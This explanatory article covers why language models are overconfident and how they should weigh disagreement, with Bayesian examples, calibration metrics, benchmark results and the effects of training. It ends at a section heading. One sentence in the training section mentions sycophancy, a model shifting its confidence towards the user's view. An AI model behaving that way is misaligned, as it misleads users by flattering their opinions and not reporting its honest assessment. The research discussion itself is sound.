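# Why language models are overconfident and weigh disagreement badly

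## What would it mean to weigh a disagreement correctly?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It will usually answer a factual question, and it can also estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Many models are overconfident, meaning that their estimates are higher than their accuracy warrants. This matters a good deal when someone disagrees with them. Users contradict chatbots every day, and developers now build systems in which several models read one another's answers. A model can keep a wrong answer despite a good objection, or give up a correct one because of a bad objection. To say that a model does either too often, we need an account of how it should have responded.

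*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind and University College London that tested models on the latitudes of towns. In the paper's example, a model is asked whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and it answers 25.3. It is then told that another model, with 70% accuracy on such questions, chose 16.8, and is invited to reconsider. The correct answer is 16.8, since the researchers made each wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true latitude. The model's confidence in its first answer and the other model's accuracy are enough to compute how sure it should be after hearing the second opinion.

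### Confidence and its scores

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. If the model writes "80%", that is its stated confidence. Another way is to read the probabilities inside the model. Before writing each token (a word or part of one), the model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of "b" straight after "My answer is:" is the model's token confidence in b. If there are two options and b's logit is 3 points higher than a's, the formula gives b about 95%. Before applying the formula, Kumaran and colleagues divide the logits by a constant, the temperature, which they choose so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of questions. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the best constant was 3.3, which lowers the probability of b in this example to 71%.

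Token confidence depends heavily on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only that text. Average token confidence was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across 20 pairings of a model with a question set, confidence was below accuracy in 18 after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. An experimenter could therefore call the same model underconfident or overconfident about the same answers. The five main models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), though the effect also appeared in four larger ones of up to 72 billion.

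It also matters when a model's confidence is measured. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on models that reason before they answer, distinguishes confidence before the reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence after the answer, which estimates whether that particular answer is right. The second estimate is the relevant one when another model has just contradicted the answer.

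Showing that a confidence of 80% was mistaken takes a batch of answers, not just one. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives another 40 with 55% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

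ECE doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A "flat" model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to trust. A "graded" model also gets 70 right, but it assigns 90% confidence on half the questions, where 45 of 50 answers are right, and 50% on the other half, where 25 of 50 are. Its ECE is also zero. The Brier score, which does distinguish the two models, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The flat model's average is 0.21 and the graded model's is 0.17. Many papers also report AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong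 one, with ties counting half. It is 0.50 for the flat model, which is chance level, and about 0.74 for the graded one.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. The calculation is easiest in odds. Say a model is 80% sure of option A, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an advisor with 70% accuracy picks B. If B is correct, the advisor picks it 70% of the time; if A is correct, the advisor picks B 30% of the time. The advice is therefore 7/3 times as likely if B is correct, and the odds on A must shrink by that factor, from 4 to about 1.71. That is a probability of 63%. Taking natural logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

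log-odds of A after the advice = log-odds of A before − ln(0.7 / 0.3)

0.54 = 1.39 − 0.85

The model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. In the Ban Pa Sak case, a model that began 80% sure of 25.3 should stay with 25.3, even though that answer is wrong. Weighing disagreement correctly gives better results over many questions, but it can still leave the model with a wrong answer on any one of them.

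If a second advisor of the same quality worked independently and also picks B, the log-odds of A fall by another 0.85, to −0.31. The probability of A is then about 42%, so the model should switch to B. If the second advisor copied the first, the model should subtract nothing, because the copy would have given the same answer whichever option was correct. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) that, similarly, a handful of people who reach a belief independently may be better evidence than millions who took it from one another. Real models often share errors, so the right amount to subtract for a second model is usually between zero and 0.85.

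With a single advisor and two options, this reduces to a simple rule that a model should switch if the advisor's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The calculation changes with more options. Suppose an advisor on a four-option question is right 70% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, so that it names each wrong option 10% of the time. The advisor is then seven times as likely to vote for B if B is correct as it is if A is correct. After a vote for B, a model that began 80% sure of A, with the rest spread evenly, should drop to about 57% on A and rise to about 33% on B.

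Averaging two opinions is a shortcut that fails even when both people lean the same way, as Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) show in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. Suppose one person is 80% sure of A and another, with separate evidence, is 70% sure. Averaging gives 75%, so the first person becomes less sure of A after hearing a second opinion in its favour. Multiplying the odds gives about 90%. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), when the opinions are about objective chances, multiplication in effect adds the other party's evidence to one's own. Easwaran and colleagues say multiplication is also a shortcut, and that it goes wrong when the two parties' evidence overlaps.

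Now suppose the model starts out 99% sure of A but is right only 80% of the time when it is that confident. Its log-odds start at 4.60 when they should start at 1.39. Two independent advisors who favor B lower them to 2.90, which leaves the model about 95% sure of A. It would take six such advisors to change its answer, when two should have been enough. The model subtracts the right amount for each advisor, so the error comes entirely from its overconfident starting point.

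The starting figure is plausible. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

A stubborn model may therefore start from a bad initial probability, update it incorrectly, or both, and a good test has to tell these apart. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring deference to users, tests only the updating. It applies Bayes' rule to the model's own initial probability and compares the result with the probability the model reports after seeing the evidence. A model can pass this test from an absurd starting point, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also checks whether models arrive at an answer that the experimenters have fixed independently. It finds that models generally violate Bayes'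 rule when they update within a conversation. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) had earlier found that larger and more capable models were more consistent with the rule. The two results are compatible if more capable models follow the rule more closely but still violate it.

Weighing a disagreement correctly also depends on the confidence the model starts from, and philosophers have long disputed the human version of this question. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which holds that if you disagree with someone you regard as an equally good judge, you should think it 50% likely that you are the one who is right. Imagine two friends who judge a long series of horse races, often disagree, and never learn the results. If each could reasonably be 70% sure of being right in every dispute, each could conclude from the disagreements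 alone that the other was the worse judge, which is absurd. But if a friend works out a modest restaurant bill at $280 and you get $28, Elga lets you stay confident, because you would have expected beforehand to be right in any dispute where the other answer looked insane. Kelly objects that equal weight ignores the evidence both people were judging. On Kelly's total evidence view, that evidence still counts alongside the disagreement, so a mathematician with a sound proof should lose some confidence when a colleague rejects it, but need not fall to even odds. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* is one reply to Kelly. Applied to models, Elga's view implies that a model that is right 80% of the time when it says 99% should start from 80%. Kelly's view lets it start higher on a question where it has a valid derivation. However, a flawed derivation can look just as convincing to whoever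 produced it, and Kelly grants that people cannot reliably tell the difference. For a model that says 99% about nearly everything, the track record seems the safer starting point.

### Measuring a change of mind

In most experiments, researchers don't compute a Bayesian answer. They ask the model a question, record its answer, show it a disagreement, and ask again. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, report two rates from this procedure. Harmful revision is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, and beneficial revision is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, use peers (other models, real or simulated) who all give the same answer. Resistance is the share of right answers a model keeps when the peers give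 a wrong one, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when they give the right one. A model that gives up a right answer does not always adopt the peers' answer. In 2 to 9% of cases, the models picked something else or declined to answer.

Neither resistance nor receptivity means much without the other. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly before seeing their peers' answers. Model X has a resistance of 90% and a receptivity of 20%, while Model Y has 70% for both. Assume the peers are unanimous and equally likely to be right whether or not the model was. A model keeps a right answer if the peers are also right, or if they are wrong and it resists them. It corrects a wrong answer only if the peers are right and it adopts their answer. When the peers are right 80% of the time, X keeps 68.6 of its right answers and corrects 4.8 wrong ones, while Y keeps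 65.8 and corrects 16.8.

| How often the peers are right | Right answers, model X | Right answers, model Y | Right answers if the model ignores peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73 | 83 | 70 |
| 30% | 67 | 62 | 70 |

The two models do equally well when the peers are right about 48% of the time. A test in which the peers are always wrong would always rank X first, even when Y is the more useful model. Both models would have done better to ignore peers as inaccurate as those in the second row.

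Perfect resistance is also the wrong target. Suppose the graded model from earlier, which is 90% sure on half its questions and 50% sure on the rest, answers 100 two-option questions with one advisor who is 70% accurate. Following the Bayesian rule, it keeps its own answers on the first half, where 45 are right, and takes the advisor's on the second half, where 35 are right. It gets 80 right in total, while it and the advisor would each get 70 alone. Its resistance is 45 out of 70, or 64%, and its receptivity is 25 out of 30, or 83%. On a test of resistance alone, this ideal reasoner would score below model X. The flat model has the same accuracy and the same perfect ECE, but it gains nothing from the advisor because it is 70% confident on every question and can't tell when to defer.

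Several features of the experiments can distort these measures. One is that models change their answers for no good reason. In one of Qu and colleagues' conditions, six simulated peers all said they were unsure, yet the four models tested, small open ones released in 2024, still changed 25% of their answers. Researchers need a baseline like this before they can attribute a revision rate to the peers.

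Lucky guesses also make harmful revisions hard to measure. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions is right once for every three times it is wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 23 models that Hussain and Nielbo tested averaged about 37% correct. If they guessed blindly whenever they did not know the answer, their 63 misses per hundred questions imply 21 lucky guesses, or 57% of their correct answers. Dropping a guess because a peer disagrees is often sensible, but the experiment counts it as a harmful revision when the guess was correct. As a partial remedy, Hussain and Nielbo look separately at answers that the model had already kept after one wrong peer disagreed, since it is more likely to have known those.

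Comparing harmful with beneficial revision introduces a different bias, because harmful revision is measured on questions the model initially got right and beneficial revision on questions it got wrong, which are probably harder. Qu and colleagues give this as one possible reason their models were easier to mislead than to correct. The bias also complicates comparisons between models, because the questions a strong model misses are likely to be harder than those a weak model misses.

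Most of the peers in these studies are invented. Kumaran and colleagues made up their advisor's answers and stated accuracy to suit each condition. Hussain and Nielbo scripted their peers and list this as a limitation. Scripting gives the experimenter control, but it also makes unanimous error as common as the design requires, and such error may be rare among real, independent peers on a question the model knows. If six independent advisors with 70% accuracy all chose B, Bayes' rule would lower even a well-calibrated 99% confidence in A to 38%. A model that then switched to B would have been misled, but it would have reasoned correctly from the information it had. When a prompt doesn't state how reliable the peers are, as in Qu and colleagues' study, we can count the harmful revisions but can't tell how many were mistakes in weighing.

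Most of those peers also give bare answers, such as "I go with (B)". This gives the model no argument to examine, so it can only trust the speaker or trust itself. Testing how well models judge arguments requires objections that vary in quality. A 2026 technical report by jbarnes850, *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?*, uses written critiques, some of which identify a real error while others wrongly find fault with a correct answer. It measures discrimination, which is how much more often a model revises its answer after a sound objection than after an unsound one. The report expresses this as d-prime, a statistic from perception research that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to favour one response. A model that revises equally often in both cases has a d-prime of zero.

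Comparing two models from 2026 shows why a model's ability to tell sound criticism from unsound has to be measured separately from its lean toward keeping or changing its answer. Qwen3.5 9B revised 92% of its wrong answers after sound criticism and 36% of its right answers after unsound criticism. For Gemma 4 26B the figures were 64% and 10%. Their d-primes, which measure that ability, are close, at 1.79 for Qwen and 1.64 for Gemma, with overlapping margins of error. The main difference is that Gemma is more reluctant to change its answer, which would make it look far more reliable in a test that used only unsound criticism.

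In the experiment, sound critiques went only to wrong answers and unsound ones only to right answers, so a model could do well on this measure just by being less sure of its wrong answers, without reading the critiques. The graded model above was given only a bare disagreement, yet it revised 83% of its wrong answers and 36% of its right ones, for a d-prime of about 1.3. A better test would also give models unsound criticism of their wrong answers and check whether they revise those answers less often than when the criticism is sound.

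## How overconfident are current models, and what makes them so?

A model that starts out too sure of an answer will keep it too long, even if it weighs every objection correctly. How overconfident the models of 2026 are depends mainly on how hard the questions are. On easy questions, the newest models are about as accurate as their stated confidence implies, and sometimes more accurate. On harder ones, their accuracy falls but their confidence barely changes. On the hardest exam in wide use, most leading models have calibration errors between about 40 and 60 percentage points.

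### Confidence that barely responds to difficulty

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the flagship models of six companies on the kind of work a junior financial analyst does. Each model answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented documents, and rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it held the whole archive. Five of the six also took an easier quiz on reading values off charts. The table gives average confidence and accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

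| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy | Fable 5, confidence | Fable 5, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Needed documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Whole archive | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

(The last row leaves out four answers for which Fable 5 gave no number.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about 98% on all three tasks, so it was well calibrated on the quiz but overconfident by 19 points on the whole archive. Fable 5's average confidence also varied little between tasks, but it was lower on all three, so Fable 5 was underconfident on the quiz and overconfident by 8 points on the archive.

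Within a task, though, Fable 5's confidence helped separate good answers from bad ones. When the folder held only the needed documents, Fable 5 was right on 95% of the answers it rated at 90 or above and on 65% of those it rated in the 80s. GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers at 90 or above. A model this confident would be hard to correct. On a two-option question, five independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time would have to disagree with it before it changed its answer, when two should be enough.

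These gaps are probably somewhat too large. Sánchez's grading program rejected some correct answers because of their formatting, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". A more lenient program changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts, all from incorrect to correct. The sample is also small, and Sánchez declines to use it to rank the models.

Psychologists have long called the same pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for it in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, following an analysis plan they had registered in advance. Across all questions, the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 59% correct. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and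 reading comprehension.

One of their tests varied only the difficulty. Each model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the true chance. For the one-year margin, the models' confidence averaged 34%, while the true chance was about 10%. Over the whole test, the six ordinary chat models were overconfident by 14 percentage points. The five reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, were almost exactly right on average.

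Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rose as the task got harder. A slope of 1 would mean that confidence didn't change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, while the reasoning models averaged 0.17. The low slope is encouraging, but questions about life expectancy suit reasoning models unusually well, because the models can work out the odds from what they know, which they can't do for an obscure date.

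The hard-easy effect can arise simply because confidence responds only partly to difficulty, which makes it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. So no single number can measure how overconfident a model is, since the result depends largely on which questions are chosen.

### The hardest exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the extreme case. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built it from experts' questions, 2,500 in all, ranging from mathematics to the humanities. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does, and it is never lower than the ECE for the same bins.

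When the exam came out in early 2025, models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. In late 2026 the leading entry had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39 points. Higher accuracy accounts for some of that improvement, since a model that is always 90% sure becomes better calibrated just by being right more often. It can't account for all the differences between models. Two entries with almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, had errors of 20 and 51 points. A Wikipedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale's figures from February 2026 for some well-known models:

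| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |

The exam makes models look more overconfident than they are, for two reasons. First, contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence will get about 200 wrong. On an exam made up of those 200 questions, it would have 80% confidence and no right answers. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, but they probably make some of the same mistakes as their predecessors. Second, some of the official answers are wrong, so a model that confidently gives the right answer can be marked as confidently wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated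 that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's organisers partly confirmed this.

One of these models did very differently on a test with no such selection. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench*. The four kinds of question test exact arithmetic, picturing a physical scene, finding a particular word in a famous book, and facts the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and was slightly underconfident on all four kinds. GPT-5 did about as well, at 0.067. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model, had an ECE of 0.344. Its Brier score of 0.367 was about twice as bad as the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

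Calibration improved between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6, though not steadily. The Brier score fell from 0.191 for Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6, but this score also improves with accuracy, which rose over the same period. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.124 to 0.141 before falling to 0.069, so calibration clearly improved only with Opus 4.6.

Calibration on proofs falls somewhere in between. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and higher errors for the other models tested. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence rating, its error was under one point, but most of the other models were least reliable when they were most confident.

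Everyday questions produce fewer errors, but the errors can be hard to spot. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots 22 questions about UK life and politics every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many of the answers were reliable, but the chatbots repeatedly presented outdated rules or figures as current. Full Fact did not measure confidence numerically, but a model would have difficulty detecting this type of error because the answer was once correct.

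### Does thinking longer help?

Reasoning models do well when they can calculate the odds, but longer reasoning doesn't make them well calibrated in general. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, EACL 2026) tested four models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. All four tended to be overconfident, and they often gave confidence above 85% for wrong answers. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the question sets was −1, so the error rose steadily as accuracy fell, as it would for a model that gave the same high confidence to every answer. Claude was the best calibrated of the four, and its calibration error followed accuracy less closely.

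The researchers varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks for short and often obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little, the ECE rose by much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. Averaged over all the question sets, deeper reasoning improved calibration, so the abstract's claim that it makes reasoning models more overconfident is too broad. Deeper reasoning worsens calibration when the model can't work out the answer, because the extra text then mostly adds support for a guess.

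ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a similar limit in GPT-5. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting and then stayed about the same, at 0.121, at high effort.

Mei and colleagues also tried introspection, in which the model reads the reasoning behind an answer in a second session and states its confidence in the answer. In their example, the model has to say what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra. It answers 1961 with 75% confidence, based on little more than the two men's biographies. The right answer is 1969. In the second session, when prompted to look for flaws, the model notes that the reasoning rests on guesswork and lowers the confidence to 20%.

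Across the three hardest question sets, prompts that asked for flaws reduced the average calibration error, while a neutral request to reconsider increased it slightly. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from finding real flaws. Telling a model to look for flaws may lower its confidence in everything, which helps an overconfident model whether or not the flaws exist. This would fit the result on StrategyQA, the easiest of the three sets, where the most critical prompt made calibration slightly worse.

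A Carnegie Mellon study suggests that older chatbots also failed to correct their overconfidence after attempting a task. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel describes how Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on several tasks, then to estimate their scores after doing them. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates somewhat, so someone who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 might typically estimate 16. Some chatbots instead grew more confident. In a drawing-recognition game, Gemini predicted about 10 correct out of 20, got fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.

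The researchers collected their data over two years with models such as ChatGPT-4 and early versions of Gemini, so those figures are out of date. They also concern a total score rather than confidence in a single answer. The only direct comparison between 2026 models and a person rests on one volunteer, who answered the ConfidenceBench questions with internet access and a minute for each. The volunteer had an ECE of 0.053, slightly better than every model, but two models had slightly better Brier scores.

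### Evidence that models can judge their own answers

A model can handle uncertainty sensibly without stating a good percentage, by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, tests this with factual questions from many fields. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining. The net score can range from −100 to 100. On the first version, released in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46, even though questions that had become too easy had been dropped.

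The published figures show that Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 reached their net scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions, so its net score of 46 means that it was wrong on about 22% and gave no definite answer on only about 10%. When Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 11% of the time. Combined with its net score, this implies that it was right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on about 5%, and gave no definite answer on more than a third. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, far more often than Gemini 4 Carbon did.

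Forecasting results are another reason not to assume that AI systems are always overconfident. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. A forecaster who regularly gave 98% to events that happened 82% of the time would do badly in this contest. However, these bots are systems built around language models, and pooling ten of them cancels some of their individual errors. The result shows that people can get good probabilities from current models, but not that a single model asked once will give one.

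Token confidence also contains more information than its raw values show. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes several ways to rescale it. The simplest is the temperature method, which Kumaran and colleagues used to bring Gemma 3 12B's confidence into line with its accuracy.

Rescaling never changes how a model's answers to two-option questions rank by confidence. If a model gave 99% to a wrong answer on one question and 90% to a right answer on another, the wrong answer would still rank higher afterwards. A constant fitted on easy questions will also be wrong for hard ones if the model's confidence doesn't drop enough on them. Users of most commercial models can't apply the method, because the companies don't give access to the logits.

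### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., September 2025) attributes much of the problem to how benchmarks grade answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and zero by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess, however small p is. Students face the same incentive in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

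Now suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. Answering earns, on average,

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold t, the examiner solves c/(1 + c) = t for the penalty and gets

c = t/(1 − t)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers means that answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A 3-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%, and a 9-point penalty raises it to 90%. AA-Omniscience uses the 1-point penalty, so a model gets the best expected net score by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

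The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both take a test of 100 four-option questions, and each has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them but can only guess on the other 40, with a 25% chance of being right. On average, a model that answers everything gets 67 right and 33 wrong, while one that declines the 40 it would have to guess gets 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Model that always answers | Model that declines 40 |
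|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 34 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −32 | 48 |
| 9 | 90% | −230 | 30 |

The model that guesses scores ten points higher under the usual grading, so a company that chose between the two models by that score would pick the one that makes eleven times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold in the instructions to each question. Without it, a model that is 60% sure can't determine whether it should answer. Stating the threshold also lets an examiner raise it and check whether the same model declines more often, as it should.

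The argument explains unwarranted answers better than it explains inflated percentages. A model could guess on every question and still truthfully report 25% confidence. Ordinary grading ignores the percentage, so it neither penalizes nor rewards a truthful report, and the inflation must have another cause.

Penalties for wrong answers also wouldn't help a model whose confidence gives no information about which of its answers are right. If it is 70% confident in every answer, it should answer every question when the confidence threshold is 50% and none when it is 75%.

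Benchmarks affect models only indirectly, by influencing which models and training methods developers keep. The same kind of grading affects models more directly when developers use it as the reward in training.

### What training does to calibration

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence the next word is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and that the model can't tell the two cases apart. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If it gives A the probability q, the average penalty is

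−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At q = 0.95 it is 0.93, because the penalty is large whenever the word turns out to be B. Statisticians call a penalty whose expected value is lowest at the true probability a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another example. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

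Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards works differently. The model writes an answer, a program checks it against the correct one, and the model receives 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, where A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%. If the model answers A with probability q, its average reward is

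0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This rises until q = 1. A model trained to that point always answers A with a token confidence of 100%, but it is right 70% of the time. In practice, developers usually stop earlier or keep the model close to its starting point, so the effect is weaker. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that such training can still put much of a model's probability on a single output.

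*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training on mathematics problems, and that the spread of its confidence shrank. A measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which is less than confidence rose, presumably because accuracy improved too. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, so the rewards used in training made an existing problem worse. The model was tested on a single mathematics competition, AIME 2024, with eight attempts at each problem.

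According to *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), this training often damages relative calibration, which means that the model's probabilities become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting the temperature could easily undo a uniform rise in confidence, but a single constant can't restore this lost information. One remedy is to also reward calibrated confidence during training.

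Preference training also damages calibration. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. This procedure does not use a proper scoring rule. If the scores favour a confident tone, the main model learns to sound confident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that the scoring models favour answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. This bias helps explain the inflated percentages that Kalai's argument does not explain. Preference training can also encourage sycophancy, in which a model shifts its confidence towards the user's view.

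The best-known measurement of the effect is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). On a set of multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of GPT-4's token confidence was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after the later training. That is a tenfold increase, but 7 percentage points is still small compared with calibration errors on hard question sets.

Stated confidence can respond to training differently from token confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a Llama model's stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. The paper presents this as confidence rising without any gain in accuracy, but the change also brought the model's average confidence much closer to its accuracy, from 33 points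 below to 8 points above. A pretrained model has had little practice in giving a percentage when asked, so the 49% may not mean much.

The survey mentioned above cites earlier work in which preference-trained models stated their confidence as percentages, and these were more reliable than the models' token probabilities. Preference training can therefore spoil one measure of confidence while the other remains usable, so anyone who says it "destroys calibration" should specify which measure they mean.

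All these comparisons use small or old models. The flagship models of 2026 went through far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 did, yet the confidence some of them state is well calibrated on moderately hard questions. Either their developers also train for calibration, or longer reasoning offsets part of the harm that reinforcement learning does to calibration. Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training would show which, but outsiders can't do this for closed models.

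Models trained directly for calibration may also learn less about their own accuracy than their scores suggest. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model would favor one answer if asked the same question many times. Consistency is often a fair guide to accuracy, because a model that is guessing tends to vary its answers. But it is misleading when a model has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer every time. A model trained this way would still be confident in that answer when challenged.

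## How can the same model be both stubborn and easily swayed?

Chatbot users complain that models stick to wrong answers and that models abandon right ones at the first objection. In their latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found both faults in one small model, Gemma 3 12B. Seeing its own earlier answer made the model too sure of that answer, while disagreement made it lose too much confidence. The same model can therefore look stubborn or easily swayed, depending on what its prompt contains.

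### Hiding a model's answer from it

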